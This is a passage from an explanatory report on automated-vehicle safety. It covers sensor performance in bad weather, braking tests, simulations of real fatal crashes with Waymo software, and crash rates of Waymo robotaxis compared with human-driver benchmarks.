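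Claims that radar is immune to weather also need some care. The simulated fog in *FogDrive* affects the camera and lidar but leaves radar data unchanged, and *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) does the same for fog and rain. Both justify this with real measurements that found very small effects. Still, Panwar and colleagues' finding that adding radar improves detection in every density of fog is partly a result of leaving the radar data unchanged. Neither paper simulates a layer of wet snow on the radar's cover.

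### Detection scores by weather

K-Radar avoids that problem by using real recordings. It is a public collection of about 35,000 moments of driving, recorded by cameras, lidar and radar in several kinds of weather. Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues (2026) used it in *RADE-Net* to compare programs that detect cars up to 72 metres ahead. The scores below are average precision on a scale of 0 to 100. A high score means the program found most of the cars and raised few false alarms.

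| Weather | Lidar (Voxel-RCNN) | Camera and lidar (MixedFusion) | Camera and radar (DPFT) | Radar (RADE-Net) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 81.8 | 84.5 | 55.7 | 60.7 |
| Overcast | 69.6 | 76.6 | 59.4 | 72.0 |
| Fog | 48.8 | 53.3 | 63.1 | 85.4 |
| Rain | 47.1 | 55.3 | 49.0 | 55.4 |
| Sleet | 46.9 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 63.6 |
| Light snow | 54.8 | 68.7 | 50.5 | 68.6 |
| Heavy snow | 37.2 | 44.9 | 50.5 | 67.6 |

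In normal weather the lidar program beats the radar program by 21 points. In heavy snow it trails by 30.

The table is best used to compare sensors in the same weather, because they were all tested on the same scenes. The scenes differed between kinds of weather, so the table doesn't reliably show how much each kind affects a sensor. Radar scored 25 points higher in fog than in normal weather, although fog doesn't improve radar. Leitgeb and colleagues attribute this to the number and distance of the cars in the different recordings. Lidar scored 12 points lower under overcast skies, although clouds don't block a beam aimed along the road.

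The cars in the table are also an easy target for radar. When the researchers trained their radar program to detect other road users too, it scored 57 for cars but only 5 for pedestrians and 1.5 for bicycles. People reflect radio waves weakly, larger objects can mask them, and the collection has few examples to learn from. A program with those scores would be useless for driving in a city, however well it found cars in the snow. (Some of the researchers work for Infineon, which makes radar chips, and to their credit they printed these figures.)

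Conditions in K-Radar may have been unusually difficult for cameras. *RAF* (2026) sorts K-Radar's 58 recordings by how much the camera could pick up. Snow, rain or fog hid the entire scene in nine of them and part of it in another 28. A car that keeps its lenses clean might do much better.

### Cleaning and combining the sensors

Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, tested what happens when sensors get dirty or damaged. They mounted two cameras, five radars and four lidars on a car and put damaged or dirty covers in front of them. They used sandblasted plastic to simulate a badly scratched surface and silicone sealant to simulate tree sap. The sandblasted covers weakened the response of cameras and lidars. The sealant did less harm, and sometimes strengthened the signal by acting as a lens. When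 the researchers tested complete driver-assistance systems, some switched off, some performed worse and some worked as before.

Switching off is reasonable if a human is ready to drive. A driverless car would have to pull over or stop, so dirt can end a trip even when it doesn't cause a crash. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* describes heated sensors with automatic cleaning, meant to let the car keep going. Its roof lidar also has tiny wipers, according to *Is Waymo ready for winter?*. Human drivers have wipers and a heated windscreen too, and can also get out to scrape off ice.

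When one sensor fails, sensors of other types can compensate. Waymo's software relies on lidar and radar when something blocks a camera's view, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports, and Waymo (2026) credits new radar software with better performance in rain and snow. The benefit depends on whether the sensors miss the same objects. Two sensors that each miss 10% of objects for unrelated reasons will together miss only 1%, but if fog makes both miss the same objects, the second adds nothing. In fog, radar therefore complements lidar better than a camera does, despite its less detailed images, because it is less likely to miss the same objects as lidar.

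The software also has to weight the data from each sensor. A radar echo with no match in the camera image could be false, or it could come from a car hidden by snow. *Weather-Conditioned Branch Routing for Robust LiDAR-Radar 3D Object Detection* (2026) presents a program that adjusts the balance between lidar and radar according to the weather. In heavy snow on K-Radar it scored 61.4, compared with 55.1 for the best earlier method of combining the two. On a stricter test of whether it had located the car accurately, it scored 33.7 in heavy snow and 63.3 under overcast skies. The 61.4 is also below the radar-only score of 67.6 in the table. That may be due to differences between the two studies, but false echoes from one sensor can also make the combined result worse than that of the better sensor alone.

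### Stopping on wet roads and ice

Detecting a hazard is only half the job, since the car then has to stop. It keeps going at full speed until the brakes come on, so the reaction time adds to the braking distance:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + braking distance

The table applies this at 65 mph (about 95 feet per second). The assumed reaction time is 1.5 seconds for a human and 0.5 seconds for an automated system, and the assumed grip is 0.7 on a dry road, 0.5 on a wet one and 0.1 on ice. These are round numbers, and real grip varies with the tyres, the surface and the temperature.

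| Road | Braking distance | Total, human | Total, automated | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 202 ft | 345 ft | 249 ft | 28% |
| Wet | 282 ft | 425 ft | 330 ft | 22% |
| Ice | 1,411 ft | 1,554 ft | 1,459 ft | 6% |

The automated car stops 95 feet shorter in each case because it reacts a second sooner. That is more than a quarter of the stopping distance on a dry road, but it makes little difference on ice, where both cars slide for more than a quarter of a mile.

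Choosing a lower speed makes far more difference. A human driver who needs 345 feet to stop from 65 mph on a dry road would have to slow to about 29 mph to stop within that distance on ice, and the automated car would have to slow to about 31 mph. Waymo says its software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from normal road, reduces speed and braking force when grip is low, and shares what one car measures with the rest of the fleet. If it does this consistently, it could have an advantage over people who drive too fast because they misjudge the road or are in a hurry.

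Traction control gives automated cars less of an advantage, because modern human-driven cars also have anti-lock brakes and stability control, which adjust the force on individual wheels faster than a person could. Neither a human nor an automated driver can get more grip than the ice and tyres provide.

To slow down in time, a car also needs some warning of ice. Frances Zhu, who studies autonomous systems at the Colorado School of Mines, told Westword in *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?* that black ice is "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors". A Waymo employee said that the company's cars could already handle it, according to *Is Waymo ready for winter?*. Both may be right, because a car that fails to detect ice from a distance can still respond well once its wheels start to slip. Waymo tests its cars on closed icy courses, but its account of the tests gives no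 stopping distances or failure rates to show how well the cars handle black ice.

Fog also limits how fast a vehicle can go and still stop within the distance it can see. With the lidar range of about 18 metres that Lee estimated, an automated car on a wet road would have to stay below about 25 mph to stop in time. A human with 14 metres of visibility would have to stay below about 15 mph. Reaction time accounts for much of the stopping distance at such low speeds, so reacting quickly helps more in dense fog than on an icy freeway.

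### Braking tests in rain and at night

In *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), the US motoring club AAA tried to isolate the effect of rain on what a car can detect. Researchers drove 2020 models towards a soft dummy car with the wipers on while a nozzle sprayed a litre of water a minute over the windscreen. The cars hit the dummy in 17% of the runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph, which is roughly two and four collisions, as there were only about a dozen runs at each speed. In a separate test of lane keeping, which depends on cameras because radar can't detect painted lines, cars crossed a line in 69% of the wet runs.

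The road stayed dry and the water missed the radar sensors, so the test didn't measure the longer braking distance on a wet road or any effect on radar. The results are also out of date. In AAA's *Safety Progress in New AEB Technology* (2024), cars from 2024 avoided every forward collision at speeds up to 35 mph, while cars from 2017 and 2018 avoided 51%. But that comparison doesn't show how well the newer cars would perform in rain.

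For AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), researchers drove four cars at night, with low beams on, at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing an unlit track at walking pace. The drivers lifted off the accelerator after a warning but never touched the brake. The cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs (60%), whereas earlier versions of the same models had hit it every time in 2019. By day, the newer cars avoided it in 95% of runs, according to Particle.news' *AAA Tests Find 60% Nighttime Pedestrian Braking Success With Troubling High-Vis Gaps*.

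Results varied widely around this average. At night the Toyota Camry avoided the dummy in all five runs, the Tesla Model 3 in four, the Honda Accord in two and the Chevrolet Malibu in one. The Tesla began automatic braking less than 4 metres from the dummy and, in the runs where it avoided a collision, stopped only 26 to 46 cm short. If it had started braking at the same point on a wet road, it would probably have hit the dummy in those runs too.

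Reflective clothing may also prevent some systems from responding to pedestrians. When the dummy wore a road worker's reflective outfit at night, the Camry still stopped every time, but the Accord neither warned nor braked in any run. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reported a similar problem in two of the three 2023 models it tested. A Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%. Neither slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a moving person.

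The third car, a Subaru Forester, avoided the dummy in every run but one, and in complete darkness it stopped for the dummy in all four outfits. So even an ordinary car can detect pedestrians in the dark. The other two cars depended much more on light. With the dummy in black on an unlit track, the CR-V didn't slow at all on low beams but lost 40% of its speed on high beams, while the CX-5 lost 30% on low beams and 68% on high beams. Lidar supplies its own light, which should help a driverless taxi at night, but no driverless taxis took part in these tests.

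### Why a good test result may not mean fewer crashes

A vehicle's crash rate depends on how often it gets into danger as well as on how well it gets out:

crashes per mile = dangerous encounters per mile × share of encounters that end in a crash

A track test measures how often a system fails in one staged dangerous encounter. It can't measure how often such encounters occur on the road, which depends on speed, following distance, route and whether the car goes out at all in bad weather. Suppose system A fails in 10% of its dangerous encounters in fog and system B fails in 20%. If B drives slowly enough to have only a quarter as many encounters per mile, it will have half as many crashes per mile, despite doing worse on the track.

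The pedestrian track tests don't fully predict results on real roads. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) found that cars with pedestrian braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but that there was no difference on unlit roads at night. One likely reason is that most of the track runs described here were at 25 mph, while traffic on dark roads outside towns often goes much faster. In IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, which covered 2022 models, none of the cars with the second-best rating could avoid a dummy walking along the road at an approach speed of 37 mph.

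Carmakers have had a strong incentive to improve since then. IIHS now gives more weight to performance at night, and a car needs the top IIHS rating for pedestrian braking to win the institute's highest award (IIHS, 2026). The 2022 crash study predates the cars that have done best in recent night tests, including the 2025 Camry, so its finding for dark roads may not apply to them.

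## Simulated and reconstructed crashes

Engineers can stage only a few kinds of emergency on a test track, mostly at modest speeds. They can use computer simulations to test automated driving software in crashes that killed people. Some simulations reconstruct real crashes with a different driver. Others model ordinary traffic, including driving mistakes, and measure how often the automated car crashes.

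### Replacing the driver in a real crash

In counterfactual simulation, researchers reconstruct a crash from police reports, photographs and the vehicles' data recorders, working out each vehicle's position and speed in the seconds before impact. They then put the automated car in one vehicle's place and run the scene again to see whether the crash still happens.

Timing complicates these simulations. Suppose a driver doing 65 mph in a 45 mph zone hit a car that pulled out of a side street. Software that keeps to the limit would still be well short of the side street when the other car pulled out, so it would avoid the crash only because it arrived later. On another day, it might arrive just as a car pulled out.

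Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, dealt with this by lining up the two vehicles so that they would collide if neither reacted. They started the Waymo car far enough back that its sensors couldn't yet detect the other vehicle, and let it drive normally from there. The other vehicle never braked or swerved, even if its real driver had, which generally made the test harder for Waymo.

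### Fatal crashes in Chandler

The crashes came from Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was already running driverless taxis. Police recorded 107 fatal crashes there from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm, which didn't know that Waymo would use its work, reconstructed 91 of them. Of those, 72 involved at least one vehicle that Waymo's car could replace. The researchers didn't replace motorcycles, heavy trucks or vehicles with trailers, and they left out roads with limits above 45 mph. Waymo excluded situations its cars would not have faced at the time, according to its paper *Replaying real life* (2021).

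Each vehicle was either the initiator, which made the first surprising move, such as running a red light or drifting out of its lane, or the responder, which had to react to it. These roles don't indicate legal fault. The researchers replaced one vehicle at a time, ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

| Type of crash | Avoided as initiator | Avoided as responder |
|---|---|---|
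| Intersection | 36 of 36 | 17 of 21 |
| Pedestrian | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | – |
| Cyclist | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Head-on | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Rear-end | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| All | 52 of 52 | 32 of 39 |

In the initiator's role, Waymo's software avoided every crash without braking hard or swerving. Most of the human initiators had run red lights, turned into oncoming traffic or drifted out of their lanes, and software that stops at red lights, waits for a gap and stays in its lane doesn't start those crashes. Avoiding such mistakes is a benefit, because they kill people, but this result can't show whether the software makes mistakes of its own.

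In the responder role, which is the harder test, Waymo's software avoided 82% of crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8% (three crashes), another vehicle hit the Waymo vehicle from behind. In one of these, the Waymo vehicle was waiting at a red light and could have done little.

The Waymo car had the most difficulty with left turns by other drivers. In nine simulations, it was going straight when someone turned left across its path. It avoided five of those crashes, and in the other four it hit the turning vehicle more slowly than the human driver had. In the best of those four, the speed fell from 39 to 13 mph, which cut the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. The Waymo car avoided all 12 of the other intersection crashes in which it was the responder, 11 of which involved a driver running a red light.

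Braking alone can't prevent some of these crashes. With the dry-road grip and reaction times assumed earlier, an automated car at 45 mph needs about 130 feet to stop, which is two seconds of travel at that speed. A human driver needs about 196 feet, or three seconds. If the other driver turns when the car is closer than its stopping distance, the car can only swerve or brake to reduce the impact speed.

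The sample is small. A system that failed in 6% of crashes like the 52 initiator cases would still have about a 4% chance of avoiding all of them. The choice of crashes is a bigger problem, because a collection of human crashes contains only situations in which humans failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers meet a million tricky situations and crash in 100 of them. An automated system avoids 90 of those 100 crashes but crashes in 200 situations that the humans handled safely. Replaying the human crashes would suggest a 90% improvement, even though the system crashes 210 times in total and the humans only 100.

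Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say Waymo looks for its software's own failures in other ways. Their study is also dated. It tested software from February 2021 on dry roads, and Waymo's cars have since driven enough to have a substantial crash record of their own. Simulation remains useful for studying fatal crashes, which are so rare that even a large fleet has few of them.

### An attentive human in the same emergencies

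The drivers in Chandler's fatal crashes are a weak standard for comparison, since police reported that many of them were impaired. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's software with a model of a much better human driver, which they called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". The model represents a sober driver who is always looking at the hazard, and no real person drives like that all the time.

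NIEON's reaction time depends on how quickly evidence builds up against a driver's initial expectation, for example that an oncoming car will wait before turning. Once it reacts, the simulated driver brakes, reaching full force in about 0.3 seconds, and can also swerve. The researchers based its reactions on recordings of real drivers in crashes and near-crashes.

Leaving out the three rear-end crashes, there were 36 responder cases that a driver might have avoided. Waymo's software prevented 20 of them without any emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early. The comparison with NIEON covers the other 16:

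| | Waymo | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes prevented | 12 of 16 (75%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
| Pedestrian, cyclist and head-on | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Intersection | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two crashes is too small to support a firm conclusion, and a slightly different reconstruction could have reversed it. The injury estimates are more consistent. NIEON crashed in six cases, all involving left turns, and Waymo's software had a lower injury risk in every one, mainly because it reacted earlier. In three of the six, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before impact.

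However, NIEON takes over from Waymo's software only when the emergency begins, so it starts with the software's speed and position. In one case, the real driver had been going slightly below the speed limit but Waymo's software drove at the limit, so NIEON hit the other car a little harder than the human had.

More often, the model benefits from Waymo's cautious approach. Waymo's early precautions followed by NIEON's reactions would have prevented 30 of the 36 crashes, while Waymo's software alone would have prevented 32. Most of the benefit therefore came from approaching sensibly and paying attention, and only a little from reacting faster than an attentive human. Scanlon and colleagues didn't model how a careful human would have approached, so we can't tell from the study whether one would have done so as sensibly as Waymo.

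### The one-third estimate

If the approach matters that much, good sensors and freedom from alcohol won't be enough. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) made this argument using more than 5,000 crashes from a national survey. All were serious enough to need a tow truck and bring medical services to the scene. The researchers sorted the drivers' mistakes into five kinds:

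- Perception: distraction, blocked views or noticing a hazard too late.
- Prediction: misjudging a gap, another car's speed or what someone would do next.
- Planning: driving too fast for the conditions, driving aggressively or following too closely.
- Execution: steering or braking badly, including overcorrecting.
- Incapacitation: alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep.

Perception errors alone explained 23% of the crashes, and incapacitation another 10%. IIHS assumed that automated cars would prevent all of these crashes, a third of the total. This assumption is generous because it requires every vehicle on the road to be automated, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions. The other two thirds might still happen if automated cars took the same risks as people. Cutting crashes by a third would only lower the crash rate to Goodall's estimate for careful human drivers.

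This condition is easily left out, as it was in the Claims Journal headline *Institute Says Self-Driving Cars Could Prevent Only a Third of U.S. Crashes* (2020). Jessica Cicchino, one of the researchers, told the outlet that the aim was to show what would happen if developers didn't deal with the other kinds of error.

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a consortium of self-driving companies and researchers, replied that developers can deal with them by building cars that obey the speed limit and keep their distance. Fudzilla's *Self driving cars will only stop a third of US crashes* reports that, by the consortium's reading of the same study, 72% of crashes were avoidable once those caused by speeding and breaking traffic laws were included.

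The two sides disagree less than their estimates suggest. The gap between 33% and 72% is about equal to the share of crashes in which IIHS found planning errors, roughly 40%. IIHS also agrees that automated cars could avoid such errors if their designers put safety ahead of speed and convenience, but it worries that passengers will have other priorities. In the Chandler simulations, Waymo's software kept to the speed limit and started none of the crashes, which supports the consortium's reply for at least one company.

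Still, 72% is an upper limit, and neither figure accounts for new crashes that automation might cause. An automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. According to IIHS, the system had trouble identifying her at first, and even after identifying her, it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car.

### Simulating ordinary traffic

To find crashes that automation adds, researchers have to simulate whole journeys, including the many situations that people handle without trouble. The other drivers in the simulation must make mistakes about as often as real drivers do. Liu, Yan and colleagues at the University of Michigan introduced a method for this, the Driving Intelligence Test, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

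*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of human driving. The researchers base normal driving on recordings of real traffic. They give each simulated driver a small chance, at every moment, of overlooking one of the six nearest road users for a while, which leads to dangerous lane changes, red-light running and collisions at roundabouts. They adjust the chances of different errors until the simulated drivers crash about as often as real ones, and in similar ways. After this adjustment, the simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records.

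At that rate a computer has to simulate over 300,000 miles of driving to see one crash. The researchers therefore make dangerous moves more common and then reduce the weight of each resulting crash, a technique called importance sampling:

weight = probability in normal traffic ÷ probability in the test

Suppose a dangerous lane change normally happens on one trip in 100,000, and the test makes it happen on one in 100. Each resulting crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If the automated car has 50 such crashes in 10,000 simulated trips, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 10,000, or 5 crashes per million trips. The weighting corrects for the more frequent lane changes, but not for any difference between simulated drivers and real ones.

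### A thousand times the human crash rate

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Autoware Universe, an open-source automated driving system. It drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated version of Mcity, the university's test site, which has traffic lights, roundabouts and a main road. The conditions were easy, with fair weather, daylight and a 30 mph speed limit. Autoware crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

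*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the simulator used in the test, had reported an even higher rate of 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles. It used a lower human benchmark, 1.86 per million miles, so its ratio was over 2,000. The two results come from overlapping teams using the same simulator and software, so they don't confirm each other independently. Still, no plausible change to the human benchmark would account for a ratio of 1,000.

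In both studies the researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of the surrounding vehicles, so poor sensing can't have caused the crashes. This is an extreme case of the problem IIHS described, in which a system perceives everything and still makes bad decisions.

Autoware's crash rate does not indicate how often commercial robotaxis crash. If Waymo's cars crashed as often as Autoware, they would have had more than 800,000 crashes in their 271.3 million driverless miles. The finding still shows that software can qualify as Level 4 by design and be far from safe enough for public roads.

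Liu and colleagues also tested 14 separate driving skills in 783 simulated situations, running each three times. One collision was enough to fail a skill. Autoware passed six. (The 2025 version of the paper gives both six and eight.)

| Situation | Ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out away from a crosswalk | 79% |
| Oncoming car drifts into Autoware's lane | 71% |
| Another car turns left across its path | 56% |
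| Another car enters a roundabout in front of it | 46% |
| Autoware turns right | 32% |
| Autoware enters a roundabout | 7% |
| Another car turns right in front of it | 3% |
| Autoware turns left across traffic | 3% |
| Car cuts in or strays from the next lane | 0% |
| Following another car | 0% |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 0% |
| Stopped car partly blocks the lane | 0% |
| Traffic light turns yellow | 0% |

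These percentages don't predict what would happen on an ordinary street, because the researchers left out trivial situations and concentrated on risky ones. But the 79% is still very poor, given that Autoware's normal speed in that test was only about 11 mph and the researchers had also left out situations they judged no car could escape.

At roundabouts, Autoware often crashed because it had the right of way and didn't react to an aggressive driver until that driver was already in its path. It could also be too cautious. At one intersection, it stopped at a green light for a car on the cross street because its predictions didn't account for that car's red light. Another fault left it stuck in a small roundabout, and Autoware's developers fixed that fault after the researchers reported it.

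The team then took two real cars to the Mcity track. A Lincoln running Autoware drove among virtual vehicles and again had several crashes, including one with a virtual car that ran a red light. A Tesla running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance system, faced a dummy car turning left and a dummy child stepping into the road. It stopped safely in all ten runs, but it was driving at only about 20 mph. Ten runs are also very few, since a system that failed one run in five would still pass all ten about 11% of the time.

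### Simulated sensors and simulated drivers

None of these simulations tested what happens when sensors work badly, as they do in fog and snow. Waymo's simulator reproduced the typical range, field of view and delays of its sensors, so a rare lapse, such as losing a pedestrian in glare for one second, wouldn't appear in the results. The Autoware simulations skipped perception. Both kinds of study therefore test only the software's decisions.

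The Chandler reconstructions also left out most of the surrounding traffic, because police reports seldom recorded it. The simulations therefore had no passing trucks to hide a turning car from Waymo's sensors, and usually no vehicle behind Waymo's car to hit it when it braked hard.

Sun and colleagues describe a crash in which Autoware braked to a complete stop and avoided a car that had cut in front of it, but then pulled away so slowly that the car behind hit it. A simulation containing only Autoware and the car that cut in would have recorded the encounter as a success.

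Michigan's simulated traffic can produce such chains of events, but its drivers behave as people do around other human drivers. Real drivers might give a robotaxi extra room, or learn that it always yields and cut in front of it more often. Liu and colleagues checked their simulated crashes against local records, but they had no matching real-world data for traffic density, speeds or waits at lights. These affect how often an automated car gets into difficult situations.

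## Crash rates of driverless cars on city streets

Cars in daily service meet real drivers, real weather and dirty sensors, so their crash record covers much of what simulations leave out. Calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven, which in the United States only Waymo publishes for driverless operation. Most of what is known about how often driverless cars crash on city streets is therefore about Waymo.

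### Waymo's results in five urban areas

Waymo's driverless cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 183 crashes over the 271.3 million miles they drove to June 2026. At the human benchmark of 3.77 per million miles, average drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance. The count includes every crash that hurt anyone, inside or outside the Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

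| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Rate ratio, injury | Rate ratio, airbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
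| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Waymo's injury rate in its worst city is 1.7 times its rate in its best, while the highest human benchmark is 3.4 times the lowest. Waymo looks 65% better than humans in Los Angeles and 90% better in San Francisco, and that gap comes mostly from the human benchmark, so how Waymo calculates the benchmark matters a lot.

The gap is at least as wide for severe crashes. Airbags went off in about 80 crashes, against an expected 437. Three crashes seriously injured or killed someone, against an expected 58, a reduction of 95%. With so few crashes, that percentage could easily shift by a few points, but luck can't explain a difference of that size.

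### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers get from police files to the benchmark for injury crashes in four steps:

1. They count the passenger vehicles in injury crashes in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. They divide that count by the miles that passenger vehicles drive on the surface streets of those counties.
3. They divide the result by 0.68, to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.
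4. They reweight the rate towards the districts where Waymo's cars drive most.

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, introduced the fourth step. They divided each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres, worked out the human crash rate in each cell, and averaged the rates using Waymo's miles as weights:

benchmark = sum of (Waymo miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) ÷ total Waymo miles

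Robotaxis do more of their driving in commercial districts than other cars do, and people crash more often there. Reweighting the human injury benchmark to match where robotaxis drive raised it by 38% in San Francisco, 34% in Los Angeles and 19% in Phoenix. The adjustment doesn't always favor Waymo. It lowered the benchmark for the company's first 100,000 miles in San Francisco, which were mostly in the Sunset, a district where people crash less than elsewhere in the city.

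Steps 3 and 4 both make Waymo look better today, so it is worth seeing what happens without them. Release notes from Waymo (2025) give the average effect of the reweighting in data to July 2024, when it raised the injury benchmark from 2.97 to 3.84, or by 29%. If that percentage still holds, the results would be:

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 0.18 |
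| Without reweighting | 2.92 | 0.23 |
| Without the under-reporting correction | 2.56 | 0.26 |
| Without either | 1.99 | 0.34 |

Waymo has 66% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers even without corrections for the crashes that people don't report and the busy districts where robotaxis work. Both corrections are justified, so the uncorrected figure understates Waymo's advantage.

The match is still imperfect because one cell can contain a main road and a dozen side streets, and Waymo's cars may use the main road more than other drivers do. Chen and colleagues also note that Waymo's cars did not operate in the heaviest rain, fog and blowing sand at the time, whereas the human figures include crashes in that weather. They say such weather was fairly rare where Waymo drove.

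### Whether the total includes freeway miles

The human benchmark excludes freeways, but Waymo doesn't make clear whether its 271.3 million miles do. The company divides its crashes by that whole total (183 ÷ 271.3 = 0.67 crashes per million miles). If the total includes freeway miles, which are safer, they lower Waymo's crash rate but not the human one.

The effect is probably small. Suppose 10% of Waymo's miles were on freeways, and that human drivers have 2.8 times as many injury crashes per mile on surface streets, the largest difference in the five metropolitan areas. A fair benchmark would then be

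0.9 × 3.77 + 0.1 × (3.77 ÷ 2.8) = 3.53

and the rate ratio would be 0.19 instead of 0.18. Even if 30% of the miles were on freeways, the ratio would rise only to 0.22. Waymo calls its freeway mileage limited, so the true share is unlikely to be anywhere near that high.

### The insurance institute's count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison made for IIHS. Its data end in December 2024, when freeways were still outside the operational design domain of Waymo's driverless cars and the cars had not had any crashes there.

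The researchers started with 1,692 records that companies had sent to NHTSA under the Standing General Order (SGO), the federal rule on reporting crashes that involve automation. Removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents. They then removed those that happened on private property or while a human was driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a car running over small debris. They also removed two with no usable description, which left 736.

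Researchers read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored the cost of damaged sensors and the company name on the side of the car, since neither applies to an ordinary driver. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars in driverless operation.

| Area | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Rate ratio | 95% range |
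|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.24 | 0.17–0.34 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.65 | 0.44–0.96 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.29 | 0.13–0.64 |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.03 | 0.26–4.1 |
| All | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |

Overall, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. The combined human rate gives little weight to San Francisco, where Waymo drove about a third of its miles. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city only changes the ratio of Waymo's crash rate to the human rate from 0.32 to 0.33.

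The range in the last column shows how far luck alone could have moved the result. Crashes happen more or less at random, so a count of 64 typically varies by its square root, 8, or 12.5%. A 95% range extends 1.96 times as far in each direction, on a scale of multiplication:

rate ratio = 1.28 ÷ 4.06 = 0.315

margin = e^(1.96 ÷ √64) = e^0.245 = 1.278

range = 0.315 ÷ 1.278 to 0.315 × 1.278 = 0.25 to 0.40

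The human crash count is about 900,000, so it adds almost no uncertainty. In Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes, the margin of error is a factor of e^(1.96 ÷ √2), or about 4. Waymo's crash rate there could have been anywhere from about a quarter of the human rate to about four times it, so "3% higher" is weak evidence that Waymo crashed more often. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 38 times as far in Austin as it had for this comparison, and its published injury rate there was 84% below the benchmark.

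The calculation doesn't cover errors in the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count, and the result depends heavily on that judgement. The ratio would have been 0.12 if they had counted only the 25 crashes they felt sure about, and 1.8 if they had counted all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in their sample, including the faintest contacts. Neither count is sensible, but a critic could use the second to argue from the same federal data that Waymo crashes more than people do.

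Teoh and colleagues consider their approach conservative because they included the "maybes". As a check, they looked for mentions of police involvement in the company's reports and found them for 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the rest. Those percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 crashes, slightly more than the 159 they counted, so the method may be less conservative than they suggest. However, police may be more likely to get involved in a minor crash when a car has no driver.

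### Why the San Francisco results differ

In San Francisco, Waymo reports that its cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The two figures cover different types of crashes and are based on comparisons with different groups of human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 0.31 per million miles, 76% lower than the human rate of 1.27. This comparison is based on only five Waymo crashes, but it is preferable to one that includes damage-only crashes, because California's state database is missing many of those. The human count is therefore too low, while Waymo's damage-only crashes are counted in full.

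Waymo gave that reason when it dropped police-reported crashes from its main results in June 2025. The change also removed a measure that had shown a smaller safety benefit. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an early Waymo study of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported ones.

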